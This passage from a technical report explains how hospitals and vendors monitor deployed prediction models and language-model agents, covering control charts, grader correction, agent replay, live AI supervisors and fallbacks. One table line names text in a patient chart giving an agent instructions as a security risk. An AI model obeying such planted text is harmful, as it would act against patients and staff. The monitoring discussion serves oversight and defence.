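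The weight w is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability under the feared PPV to its probability under the normal PPV. For a fall from 30% to 20%, each wrong alert adds ln(0.8 / 0.7) = 0.13 to the score S, and each correct alert subtracts 0.41. S therefore tends to fall back towards zero when the PPV is 30% and to climb when it is 20%. If the hospital investigates whenever S reaches 3, it will notice the fall after about 86 reviewed alerts on average, or six days. If the PPV stays at 30%, the hospital will investigate needlessly about once every 700 reviewed alerts, or seven weeks.

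A CUSUM always gives a false signal eventually. Some newer sequential tests limit the risk of ever giving one, however often and however long anybody looks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe one that raises an alarm when:

L > U + tolerance

L is a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, set so that it very likely holds on every day at once. U is an upper bound on the error rate before launch. In one version, U is the measured rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With 100 errors in 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the measured rate is 10% and U is 13.9%. If the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the method reports a harmful change only when L exceeds 18.9%.

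This protection against false alarms makes the test slow, and so does averaging over all results since launch. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 30%. The average since launch takes another 100 days to reach 15%. A hospital that wants to catch sudden faults therefore also needs a chart that gives more weight to recent cases.

### Control charts at two NHS Trusts

The *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service*, or FAMOS, combines several of these methods. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried it at two NHS Trusts, organisations that run public hospitals in Britain. Each trust analysed its own images and shared only summary results. The researchers simulated live monitoring by running past chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial products.

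To monitor inputs, FAMOS measured how far each image lay from its site's average. At the first site it flagged 78 of the 898 images, most of which had real problems such as poor positioning. But the researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so nearly a tenth would have exceeded it with or without drift. The flags can help staff find poor images, but the number of flags is not evidence of drift.

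FAMOS monitored outputs with a CUSUM chart that adjusts for the patient's age and sex. A statistical model estimates the probability that the product reports a given finding in such a patient, and the chart is designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Doubling the odds raises an expected 10% to 18%. The charts for three findings from one product and one from the other crossed a limit. Each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, so some signals may be due to chance. Nobody compared the findings with a correct diagnosis or introduced a known fault to test whether FAMOS would detect it.

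The most unusual part of the study tracked how often readers agreed with the software. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the products' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 70% to 83% according to the fitted model, although no individual reader's chart crossed its limit. The readers may have come to rely on the software too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. Telling which would require the correct diagnoses.

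The platform used in the study deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days. The researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late, so they could analyse inputs and outputs at only one site. A hospital investigating a complaint after two months would have the same problem.

### How a useful alert spoils its own labels

Outcomes are a fair test of a prediction only if nobody acts on it. Suppose that nurses respond to the hospital's alerts and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations that the model correctly predicted:

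| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 40 of 135 | 20 of 135 |
| Apparent PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Deteriorations without an alert | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as accurate as before, and 20 patients a day are better off. But more effective treatment makes the model appear worse, so a control chart set to detect a fall to 20% would soon signal, and a manager might switch the alert off.

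Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction:

true PPV = apparent PPV − C / P(alert)

C is the alert's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. Here the alert lowers the rate from 5% to 3%, so C is −2%, and 14.8% + (2% / 13.5%) gives back the original 30%. C is hard to find because the hospital never observes what would have happened without the alert. Comparing with the rate before launch would give the wrong value if patients have become sicker since then.

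Ansari and colleagues therefore calculate C from the effect of the treatment and the share of patients who receive it before and after launch. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 10% to 20%, C is −20% × 20% + 20% × 10% = −2%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the apparent PPV had a relative error of about 65% when 16% more patients received treatment. The method assumes that researchers know every reason doctors treat some patients and not others, which nobody can verify. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it would need to be extended for a score that a hospital recalculates every morning.

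A more direct way is to withhold the alert from some patients at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose random assignment of predictions, ideally before anyone trains a model, to test whether predictions change outcomes. If a₀ and a₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups, each group needs about this many cases:

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

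For rates of 30% without the alert and 15% with it, N is about 60. But at the size the formula gives, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the trial would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect takes about 120 patients per group. In the group without alerts, 36 patients would then deteriorate, and an alert could have let a nurse prevent 18 of those cases. Ansari and colleagues raise this ethical objection to withholding an alert once it has become part of normal care. The silent run before launch is usually the last chance to collect undistorted labels without facing this objection.

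The opposite distortion, in which a harmful model looks accurate, is more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors choose palliative care over an attempt at a cure, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct even if treatment would have worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and keep a good AUC after launch. A lower AUC may even mean that the model is helping patients. A hospital therefore also has to track overall patient outcomes, although changes in staffing or season affect those too.

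Retraining can build the distortion into the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a model that learns from patients whom an earlier alert saved may underestimate the risk of similar patients. If those patients then get no alert, they may not get the treatment either. Clinicians can limit the problem by reviewing a sample of alerts and judging whether each patient was deteriorating when the alert went out, regardless of what happened afterwards.

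### Monitoring language models and agents

Many language-model products never receive labels. Unless a nurse corrects a note the model drafted, nothing in the record shows that it was wrong. Teams often have a second language model grade the answers, but the grader also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty notes and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 5% of notes are faulty, it flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5% of all notes. If the faulty share doubles to 10%, it flags 17%, so the flagged rate rises by only about a quarter.

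Zhang and colleagues correct a grader with a small random sample that people have checked. In its simplest form the estimate is:

error rate = share flagged in unchecked notes + (share truly faulty − share flagged) in checked notes

Suppose the grader flags 8% of 1,000 notes that physicians have not checked. In another 100 notes, physicians find 12 faulty ones and the grader flags 7. The estimated share of faulty notes is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%. This estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, but a bad grader makes it less precise.

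Adding graded answers to the true labels sped up detection only modestly. In an experiment with a small question-answering model, the questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. At each step the monitor received 15 graded answers and one with a true label. It raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, compared with step 530 for the same test using true labels alone. Most of the delay therefore came from the scarcity of labels and the cautious test. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a total false-alarm risk of 25% by default, which many hospitals would find too high.

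Scores may also shift when the grading model's provider updates it, even if the product stays the same. A team can detect this by having the grader rescore a fixed set of old answers every week. A grader from the same family as the product's model may also miss the same kinds of errors, which only human checks would reveal.

An agent's execution trace, a log of each step, tool call and result, provides further evidence without labels. Naveed and colleagues list properties that teams can calculate from it, including the number of steps, the validity of tool calls, the running time and the cost. If the hospital's agent usually makes six tool calls per note and starts making eleven, something has probably changed in its tools or its model. These measures are available immediately and take little compute, but they cover only how much work the agent did and whether its calls were well formed.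 An agent that reads last year's guideline can still produce a short trace with no invalid calls. In the experiments on changing tools, most of the added errors with strong models were in planning and interpretation, which are harder to count than invalid calls.

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. They were the first sign of trouble in both Claude incidents. But ordinary variation hides small faults. Suppose a product gets 20 complaints a day. Chance produces a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a chart with limits at three standard deviations signals at 34 complaints. A fault that triples complaints among 5% of users raises the daily average only to 22. Sorting reports by model version, server pool and product makes such a fault easier to find. Users also report only what they notice, which includes a strange character in an answer but may not include a missing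 allergy.

Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from vendors' claims and informal publications such as blogs. Teams should therefore test a monitor before trusting it, for example by adding known errors to a copy of the product and counting how many the monitor detects.

### Whether to watch inputs or outcomes

The main argument for watching inputs is speed. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models in one Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time:

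| Model predicts | Wait for labels | AUC before launch and after month 6 | Calibration slope before launch and after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that predictions are too extreme. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the slope fell within the first six months, when the AUC had hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

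Calibration got worse as more inputs were missing and as data arrived later. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with calibration. A hospital can detect missing and late data as soon as the model runs, and both changed before or alongside the loss of calibration. The results suggest that a hospital should monitor its data feed more closely than patient demographics such as average age.

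These are associations at a single organisation. The deterioration and sepsis models also prompted treatment, and the labels came from routine records. Successful treatment could therefore explain some of the apparent loss of calibration, as the previous calculation illustrates.

Outcomes are worth watching because inputs are a poor guide to accuracy, as the chest X-ray experiment shows in an extreme form. Leest and colleagues also describe the correlation between drift and real performance loss as weak. They note that a failed join that blanks a whole group of columns might hardly matter, while a short delay in one important feature could do serious damage. Watching outcomes avoids this problem, but outcomes arrive late and treatment distorts them.

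For most products, it makes sense both to monitor inputs and outputs and to check a sample of outcomes. Monitoring is fast enough to show when someone should investigate, but only the checked outcomes can establish whether the model has become less accurate. An alarm about inputs should therefore lead to more reviews before anyone retrains or withdraws the model. The exception is an obvious data fault, such as a blood test missing for every patient, which the hospital should repair at once.

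Whoever investigates an alarm needs to know more than the statistics. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use knowledge of the surrounding system to interpret alarms. In its example, a website's records show a sudden drop in visits by younger users. If a marketing campaign just brought in many older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale drew younger users away, they may have to retrain the model. If another team changed the format of the logs, they have to repair the pipeline. The drift test gives the same result in all three cases, so the engineers need the campaign calendar, news of the competitor or the error logs to tell them apart.

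Many companies use such knowledge but keep it in chat threads and personal notes, where the engineer on call may not find it. The review lists methods but does not measure how much they reduce false alarms. The later experiment with the faulty join offers some evidence that such knowledge helps, because knowing about the join improved the accuracy estimates.

A hospital can start by keeping a dated list of events next to its monitoring charts, including new wards, changes in laboratory methods, software releases and new treatment guidelines. If an alarm for changes in patient age goes off on the day a geriatric ward opens, the engineer knows to check that ward and can ask clinicians to review its alerts first.

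## Finding the cause and choosing a response

The same alarm can have several causes. If the number of patients in the invented hospital who deteriorate without a warning rises from the usual ten a day to 25, the reason could be a missing blood test, a faulty software release or a new kind of patient. Each cause calls for a different response, and responding to the wrong one can make matters worse. Naveed and colleagues found that tools now do most of the watching and reporting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. None of the 94 sources they reviewed covers a whole product, so there is little guidance on following a fault from one layer to another.

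### The order of work

1. Contain the harm. The hospital tells its wards that a patient without an alert may still be at risk, and switches to its fallback, a simpler score that nurses add up from vital signs.
2. Save the evidence. Engineers copy the raw records, the inputs as the model received them, the outputs, and the versions of the model, code, settings and threshold.
3. Replay the saved inputs through the last version known to work.
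4. Split the results by patient group, server and date.
5. Change one part at a time until the fault disappears, then change it back to see whether the fault returns.

Operators should contain the harm before looking for the cause, because diagnosis is slow. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the fault that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. If a fault made a warning system miss 15 extra patients a day, a week of investigation would leave 105 patients without a warning. Operators also have to save the evidence before making any repair, since a repair often overwrites it.

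Engineers should begin the replay by running last month's inputs through last month's version, which should return the scores it gave at the time. If it does, they can exchange the inputs:

| Old version on today's inputs | New version on last month's inputs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | The new version |
| Bad | Good | The data feed, or the patients |
| Good | Good | The fit between the new version and today's inputs, or the live servers |
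| Bad | Bad | More than one fault |

Splitting the results into groups, such as by time, narrows the search further. A fault that began between two and three on Tuesday morning suggests a problem with that night's software release, while one that developed gradually over months suggests a change in the patients. But some groups will look faulty by chance, just as some prompt lines do when tested one at a time, so any suspicious group needs checking again on new data.

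### Replaying what an agent did

A risk score is easy to replay because the same inputs give almost the same score. Replaying an agent also requires engineers to restore its surroundings, because its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the log can't replace a replay, because nobody can tell from a finished log whether a step caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

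Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested diagnoses by experiment, using agents that worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. They restored the state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a corrected one, and let the same agent finish the task five times. They repeated this with the agent's original action as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway:

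effect of the correction = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs after a correction and in one of five after its original action, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. Canale and Soulis had 13 language models diagnose 62 failures. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and every model failed to repair the same five failures. One strong model did 17.1 points worse when it had to correct the last step instead of choosing a step itself. By the time a run visibly fails, it is often too late to save the run. A successful correction shows where somebody could have rescued the run, which may be later than the original mistake.

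The restored state also has to match the real one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the position of the random number generator, so all the copies drew the same wrong sequence of tool failures. When the position was saved too, every copy matched the original.

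The final results were the same throughout, so comparing only those would have hidden the discrepancy. The experiment involved no language model, and nobody knows how much such differences would change a model's behaviour. But it does show that engineers should compare a replay with the original run, not just with other replays. If exact replay is impossible, as it may be with a rented model, engineers have to run both versions many times and compare success rates.

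### Swapping models and prompts

Changing one part at a time finds a single faulty part but can miss a bad fit between two. Suppose the developers of the hospital's note-drafting agent have a new model and new prompts. They test all four combinations and count the notes that physicians accept:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 72% | 71% |
| New model | 68% | 75% |

The new model is 4 points worse than the old one with the old prompts, and 4 points better with the new prompts. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

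(75 − 71) − (68 − 72) = 8 points

If there were no interaction, the losses of 4 points and 1 point would add up, and the new combination would score 67% instead of 75%.

Whether the new model is better therefore depends on the prompts. A team that tested each change separately on the old product would see a decline both times and reject both, although together they gain 3 points. A partial rollback is risky for the same reason. If the team restores the old prompts after a complaint but keeps the new model, it gets 68%, the worst of the four results. Teams should roll back a model together with the prompts written for it.

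Interactions take more data to detect than simple differences do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this one, the team needs about 1,000 separate tasks for each combination, roughly twice as many as it would need to detect a simple difference of 8 points.

Real interactions can be much larger. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several harnesses. These are some of their results on 63 difficult command-line tasks:

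| | OpenHands harness | PI harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.14% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.21% | 60.32% |

The interaction is 38.09 points, about three times its standard error even if the four results came from separate samples of tasks. Claude appears to be the better model in one harness and far worse in the other.

Some apparent interactions are less clear. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well agents followed banking conduct rules. One model was the most compliant of those tested when the harness included a reviewer step (93.6%), and the least compliant when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching (82.1%). But with 156 cases per combination, the overall test for interactions gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive.

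For larger tables, *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, calculates an interaction for each cell:

interaction = cell − row average − column average + overall average

For the new model with the new prompts, this gives 75 − 71.5 − 73 + 71.5 = 2 points. If every cell were zero, a team could choose the model and the harness separately.

### Dividing a drop in performance

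With a predictive model, the suspects are often the inputs and the outcomes rather than two pieces of software. Once labels arrive, a hospital can divide a rise in errors between a change in its patients and a change in how their readings relate to what happens to them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use this decomposition, where e₀(x) is the error rate for patients with inputs x before the change and e₁(x) is the rate afterwards:

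effect of changed inputs = average of e₀ over new patients − average of e₀ over old patients

effect of changed relation = average of (e₁ − e₀) over new patients

Suppose the invented hospital has opened its geriatric ward:

| Age | Share before | Share after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 70% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 75 and over | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

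The overall error rate rises from 13% to 20%. With the new age mix and the old error rates, it would have been 15%. The age mix therefore accounts for 2 of the 7 points, and the other 5 come from worse predictions for older patients. The split depends on the order of calculation, as in the swap test. If the error rates are changed first, they account for 3 points and the age mix for 4.

The formula also needs comparable patients in both periods, because nobody can estimate the old error rate for a kind of patient the hospital did not have then. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the relation between inputs and outcomes only over a range of inputs that both periods share.

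Singh and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4%. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation for both effects, which can be a sign that a variable's definition has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup, so retraining would have been the wrong response to that part of the decline.

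Some methods diagnose a decline by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scoring, tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether a covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model's own degradation. The remainder can also contain a data fault that nobody has checked for. In the experiment with the music service, Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join looks like concept drift. Suppose 10% of customers are inactive and 40% of those cancel, compared with 5% of active customers. If a join wrongly records half of the active customers as inactive, the cancellation rate among "inactive" customers appears to fall from 40% to 11%, even though customers are behaving as before. It is therefore safer to check the pipeline before attributing a decline to a real change in the world.

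A change in the inputs may also be unrelated to the decline. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found large input shifts at two outside sites, but a substantial loss of accuracy at only one.

### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or wrong data | Repair the pipeline | Data stored during the fault stay wrong |
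| A new model, prompt or software version | Roll back | The old version may no longer fit, or no longer exist |
| More alerts than staff can answer | Reset the threshold | Fewer false alarms mean more missed patients |
| Risks that are consistently too high or too low | Recalibrate | The ranking of patients does not improve |
| A new relation between inputs and outcomes | Retrain | The model also learns any faults in recent data |
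| Poor results for one group | Restrict use | Staff need another procedure for that group |
| Results worse than the fallback's, with no quick remedy | Withdraw the model | Patients lose whatever benefit it still had |

When several data faults occur at once, the most visible one is not always the most harmful. Leest and colleagues introduced five faults into their music-service data and estimated how much each repair would help. In week 6, a join was failing for many customers, but repairing a payment table would have improved the predictions most. In week 12, refreshing outdated activity data lowered the F1 score because the model then missed more customers who were about to cancel. Such estimates can help a team decide what to repair first, but in this study they did not capture a sharp decline in week 8 that had another cause.

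Rollback is usually the fastest remedy for a bad release, but it works only while the old version is available. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes in open-source projects that replaced retired language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers made an estimated 82% of these changes after the provider had shut the old model down, and the median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late changes that reviewers confirmed, only 40% were repairs to a broken product. A rollback can also lose answers that the newer version gets right, as Yu and colleagues found when they went back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.

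Recalibration corrects the probabilities without reordering the patients. A common method converts each risk p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and adjusts those:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Engineers choose a and b to match recent outcomes. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% now deteriorate only 15% of the time. With b = 1, the right value of a is −0.89. The same correction lowers a predicted 10% to about 4%. A value of b below 1 moves extreme predictions towards the middle, which would suit the Russian deterioration model whose calibration slope fell to 0.71.

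If the alert only pages a nurse, recalibrating in this way and keeping the threshold at 10% has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 21%. Recalibration matters more if a doctor reads the percentage. Before making either change, the hospital has to make sure that the rate did not fall because the alert was working.

Retraining can also be limited to the people who need it. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its AUC was 0.69. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.73. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables behind the decline, raised the AUC to 0.75. The general retraining harmed one subgroup, where the AUC was 0.42, compared with 0.66 after the targeted update, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

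### How retraining makes a fault permanent

Suppose the hospital's creatinine results have been missing for 60 days, the pipeline has filled in the same normal value for every patient, and the hospital retrains its model on data from those 60 days. The new model learns to ignore creatinine, because a constant value can't help distinguish one patient from another. It relies more on other readings and does slightly better than the old model did during the fault. The test data come from the same period, so they show an improvement, and the alarm stops.

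Repairing the data feed later doesn't help, because the model no longer uses the real results that arrive every morning. A fault that engineers could have reversed in an afternoon is now part of the model's parameters, and the data feed that caused it looks normal.

Retraining during the failed join would do similar damage. The model would learn that inactivity is a weak sign of cancellation, so after the repair it would underestimate the risk for customers who really are inactive. In both cases, the team should repair the pipeline and either recompute the affected inputs from raw records or leave those days out before testing whether the model still needs retraining.

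### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested what happens when alarms trigger retraining. The study used records from 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, the model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs such as laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. The monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a model's outputs, so it needed no labels.

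These differences set off alarms:

- Age: patients under 65 differed from the reference group, and the youngest differed most.
- Source of admission: patients came from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions.
- Type of hospital: a model trained at community hospitals met different data at academic ones. The reverse move set off no alarm.
- Laboratory practice: one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a test for heart failure, and D-dimer, a test for blood clots.
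- COVID-19: the monitor detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave, but not over the pandemic period as a whole.

Neither differences in sex nor the more sensitive troponin test set off an alarm. Some detected shifts coincided with considerable losses in performance. The changes in laboratory practice lowered the AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and it fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over when the researchers moved a model from community to academic hospitals.

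One of the two remedies the study tried was transfer learning, which adjusts a model trained on other hospitals' data to the hospital where it will be used. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, while a model trained specifically for community hospitals gained 0.05 there. Adjusting the model to the type of hospital helped at every site except one. More data did not always help, because adding community patients steadily worsened the model's results at academic hospitals.

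To test the other remedy, the researchers simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020 and retrained the model when the monitor raised an alarm. Retraining after alarms worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were an update interval of 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the model lose older patterns and fit the recent data too closely.

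The paper reports that drift-triggered updating during the pandemic raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with a model that never changed. That figure is hard to believe. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model on the main disease groups in its test data, which also come from 2019 and 2020. The gains from transfer learning were about a tenth as large as the gain reported for drift-triggered updating. The result supports updating the model in that period, but not a gain of 0.44.

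The study used only past records, and no doctor saw the predictions, so it can't show whether better scores would have changed anyone's treatment. The model's alerts also didn't distort the outcomes it learned from, as they might in a working hospital. The researchers compared many update intervals, amounts of data and alarm thresholds before choosing the best, and they warn that other hospitals would have to find their own settings. A hospital that wants to copy the method would therefore need to run it first without showing doctors the predictions, and approval rules may limit which updates it can make.

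### Limiting individual errors

Diagnosis and repair take days or weeks, and the system will produce some wrong outputs in the meantime. Controls that act on each case as it arrives can limit the damage. An input limit is the easiest to add. If a creatinine result is impossible, the software withholds the score and sends the patient to a nurse. Like the range checks on the data feed, such a limit also flags some genuine extreme values and misses wrong values that look plausible.

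The software can abstain when the model itself is uncertain, for example when a patient's predicted risk is close to the threshold. If that applies to 100 of the 1,000 patients and a nurse needs five minutes for each, this takes more than eight hours of nursing time every morning. Staff also have to understand that a missing score does not mean a low risk.

More seriously, a model can be confident about data unlike its training data. Suppose a simple model calculates risk as 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = −3 + 0.01 × (creatinine − 80). A normal creatinine result of 80 gives a risk of 5%. If the pipeline converts the units twice and turns 80 into 7,072, s is about 67 and the risk is practically 100%. No patient could have that creatinine level, but a rule based on confidence would accept the score because it is so close to 100%. A simple limit on input values would catch the error.

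A language model's confidence also predicts errors better on some tasks than on others. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence best predicted the errors an update introduced on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, differences between the old and new versions' probabilities predicted them better. A team therefore has to check on its own tasks whether the model would be wrong more often on the cases where it abstains than on those it answers.

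Output checks block results that break a rule, such as a note without an allergy section or a tool call without a required argument. They take little computing time, but a valid output can still be wrong, and a strict check can end work that was nearly finished. In tests by Li and colleagues, the OpenHands harness stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failing action, and only one of those runs scored above zero. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. In one case, the model had already worked out a design, but the harness stopped the run before any code was written. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

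The lack of a limit was also harmful in the PI harness, which sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never returned. A better control gives the model an error it can act on. When the openJiuwen harness detected that a length limit had cut off an answer, it prompted the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

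### Reviewers and supervisors

Human review can catch errors that no rule describes, but it is slow. If the hospital's agent drafts 200 notes a day and a physician spends three minutes on each, review takes ten hours. If 5% of the notes are faulty, a physician who catches 80% of the faulty notes still lets two through each day. A physician who approves everything lets all ten through, each recorded as signed by a physician.

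The hospital can't tell from a high approval rate whether its reviewers are catching errors. At one of the NHS Trusts, for example, the readers could have come to agree with the software more often because they gained experience or because they trusted it too much. The hospital can check by occasionally adding notes with known errors to the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the notes before they reach a chart. It can also reserve review for the riskiest outputs, so that reviewers have more time for each note.

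A second language model can take over some of the checking. In *The Harness Is the Model*, the harness with a reviewer step got 92.1% of cases right, compared with 90.5% for the plain pipeline. A gap that small could be due to chance, and the extra step adds cost and delay.

A model that explains failures well may still be poor at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Live supervision also required an average of 17 checks per run. A team that wants a supervisor should therefore test it on live decisions, including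 in runs that would have succeeded without it.

### Keeping the fallback in working order

All these controls need a fallback for the cases they stop. For the hospital, that is the score nurses add up by hand. It will probably miss more patients than the model does, and it costs money to maintain even in years when nobody needs it, because new nurses have to learn it and somebody has to update the forms.

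A fallback can fail with the model if both depend on the same part. If the hospital's computers calculated the simpler score from the same faulty data feed, that score would be wrong on the same mornings. A second language model from the same provider does not help when the provider's whole service is down.

A fallback can also hide the failure it was meant to handle. In about 8% of the confirmed replacements that Kim studied, error-handling code had concealed the retired model's failure. Some products returned an empty result or switched to a demonstration mode. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A product should therefore tell users when it is using a fallback and alert its engineers.

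A software layer that makes it easy to switch models is not enough by itself. Only 3% of the projects' changes were in code that already had such a layer. Those changes were fairly small, but 70% of them still came after the old model had shut down. Somebody has to decide to switch and know that the alternative works. The hospital can practise this by turning off the model on an announced morning every few months, having the nurses use the manual score, and timing how long they take to score every patient.

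## Who has to monitor, and what evidence shows that it works

A hospital that has practised working without its model still has to know when to switch the model off, and it often depends on other companies to find out. One company may have trained the language model behind the hospital's note-drafting agent and another may have built the agent, so each of the three organisations can see only part of the product.

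### What each organisation can see

| Organisation | Can see | Usually can't see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, the servers, total traffic | What an answer was for, and what people did with it | The model version and the serving software |
| Product builder | Prompts, tools, the search index, its own logs | Training data, changes on the developer's servers, patients' outcomes | The harness and its default settings |
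| Organisation using the product | Local data, staff workload, outcomes | Weights, hidden prompts, often the exact version | Thresholds, staffing, whether to use the product at all |

A company can fill more than one role. Epic both trained its sepsis model and built the software that displays the alerts.

Suppose a vendor sells the deterioration alert to 200 hospitals like the invented one, which together receive 27,000 alerts a day. If a blood test stops reaching the model at one hospital, the total falls by 15 a day, or 0.06%. The vendor could not notice a drop that small in the total, but the hospital could find the fault in minutes by counting blank results for that test.

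Suppose a software update makes the alert miss one more patient a day at every hospital. Each hospital usually has ten missed patients a day, and that number varies by about three by chance, so nobody notices an eleventh. Across all 200 hospitals, the daily total rises from 2,000 to 2,200, an increase of more than four standard deviations. The vendor could detect this in a day, but only if the hospitals send it their counts, because only the hospitals know which patients deteriorated.

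### What practitioners told NIST

Practitioners report that little information moves between organisations in this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results as NIST AI 800-4. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, which makes 216, although the publication gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments into six categories of monitoring. The hospital examples here are invented:

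| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of alerts that are correct |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Whether all scores arrive by 6.15 a.m. |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether nurses have begun to ignore pages |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Whether text in a chart can give the agent instructions |
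| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether the hospital keeps its logs long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether care gets worse for one group across many hospitals |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

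Attendees described fragmented logging as one barrier. If a nurse complains about a note from 9.40 a.m., the evidence may be spread across the hospital's record system, the builder's server and the developer's server. Unless all three logs carry the same identifier for that request, an engineer has to guess from the timestamps which entries belong together.

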